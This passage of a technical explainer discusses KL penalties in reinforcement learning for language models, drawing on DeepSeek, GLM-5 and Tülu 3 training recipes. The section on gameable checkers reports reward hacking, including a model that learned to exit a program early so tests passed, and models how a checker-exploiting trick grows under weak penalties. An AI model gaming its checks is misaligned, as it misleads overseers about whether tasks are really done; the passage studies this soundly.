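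Saving memory is a weaker reason to drop the KL term for large developers than for small ones. A reference model is as large as the model in training, which for R1 meant 671 billion parameters, and it has to process every sampled response. But it needs no gradients, and DeepSeek's software moves it out of the processors' memory when that phase ends. For DeepSeek-V4, the company loaded more than ten specialist teacher models on demand from shared storage and cached their final internal states. A developer that can do this can also run a single reference model. A research group with a few processors may have to choose between a reference model and a larger batch.

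### When the checker can be gamed

A checker solves the problem of reward validity only if passing the check means doing the task. In mathematics, faulty reasoning can still produce the correct final number, and DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training data because their correctness was hard to determine. R1's science questions were multiple-choice, so a guess among four options passes a quarter of the time. Code is checked with a finite set of tests, so incorrect code can also pass. In a 2025 paper on monitoring reasoning models, Bowen Baker and co-workers at OpenAI described a model that learned during training to end a program early, so it passed without running all the tests.

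Checkers and learned rewards also overlap. The "binary outcome rewards" in *GLM-5* come from judge models as well as automatic evaluation systems. For hard-to-verify tasks, *DeepSeek-V4* uses the language model itself as the judge, guided by written criteria, and trains its judging with reinforcement learning too. Ziegler and colleagues' worry about text on which the reward is no longer valid applies directly to such judges.

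Whether a KL penalty would help depends on its strength. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which studies training with unreliable checkers, derives the penalty's pull on a model choosing between good and bad answers as β times the difference in log-odds between the model and its reference. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard problem passes 30 percent of the time, the model cannot improve on that, and a trick that passes every time has a reference probability of one in a million. The trick's expected reward is 0.7 higher, so the optimum multiplies its reference odds by $e^{0.7/\beta}$.

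| β | Probability of using the trick at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 55% |
| 0.001 | Almost 100% |

The reason for the penalty therefore still applies wherever a model can exploit a flaw in the checker, but a β as small as DeepSeek-R1's would give almost no protection. A larger β would give more protection but would also slow the learning of genuine solutions that the reference model rarely finds. Fixing the checker avoids this slowdown, provided someone notices the exploit. In Tülu 3's experiments with checkable rewards, a lower β let the model earn more reward and move further from its reference, but its average score across the tests tended to fall.

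### The case for keeping a KL term

Different tasks need KL penalties of different strengths. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none, and keeps the term available for other domains. The paper also corrects the K3 estimator, whose gradient gives very large weights to tokens that are much less likely under the trained model than under the reference. Faulty implementations may therefore explain some of the poor reputation of KL penalties.

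Another reason to use a KL term is that it could stabilize asynchronous training, as Shah and colleagues found. Asynchronous training is common for agents because their tasks take so long. Most of the newest agent recipes instead limit the difference between the model in training and the one that produced the samples. Lambert explains that in conversations of more than 20 turns, this difference causes failures sooner than drift from the original model does. In TMax, instability grew after about 10 turns and was absent below 5. GLM-5's developers ignore tokens whose probabilities have changed too much since sampling, and discard responses from copies of the model that are too old. These measures protect the update calculation, but they would not stop the model from slowly losing abilities.

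The evidence on forgetting only partly supports the penalty. Lambert cites a 2026 study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which forgetting closely followed the forward KL from the original model to the trained one, measured on the new task. Even without a penalty, reinforcement learning on fresh samples tended to find solutions closer to the original model than supervised fine-tuning did. Drift therefore matters, but dropping the penalty may cause less forgetting than one would expect. A strong penalty also doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its abilities. Raising InstructGPT's β a hundredfold, to 2, did not fully eliminate the drop in its scores on standard language tests.

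GLM-5's developers removed the KL term from reinforcement learning and then added a separate stage to repair the damage. They found that training for one goal after another could erode earlier skills. In the final stage, the model generates responses to prompts from the earlier stages, and the final checkpoint of the relevant stage acts as its teacher. Each token's advantage is

$$A = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}{\pi_\theta},$$

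which averages to minus the reverse KL from the model to the teacher. This is the KL-regularized objective without a task reward and with the teacher as the reference.

*DeepSeek-V4* goes further and replaces its predecessor's mixed reinforcement-learning stage with this kind of distillation. Its loss is a weighted sum of reverse KLs to the specialists. DeepSeek computes each KL over the whole vocabulary at every token because estimates from single sampled tokens were noisy and often made training unstable. If the weights sum to one and every specialist covers the same prompt, the exact optimum is a normalized geometric average of their distributions. With a single specialist, the optimum is that specialist's distribution, since the loss has no reward term to tilt it.
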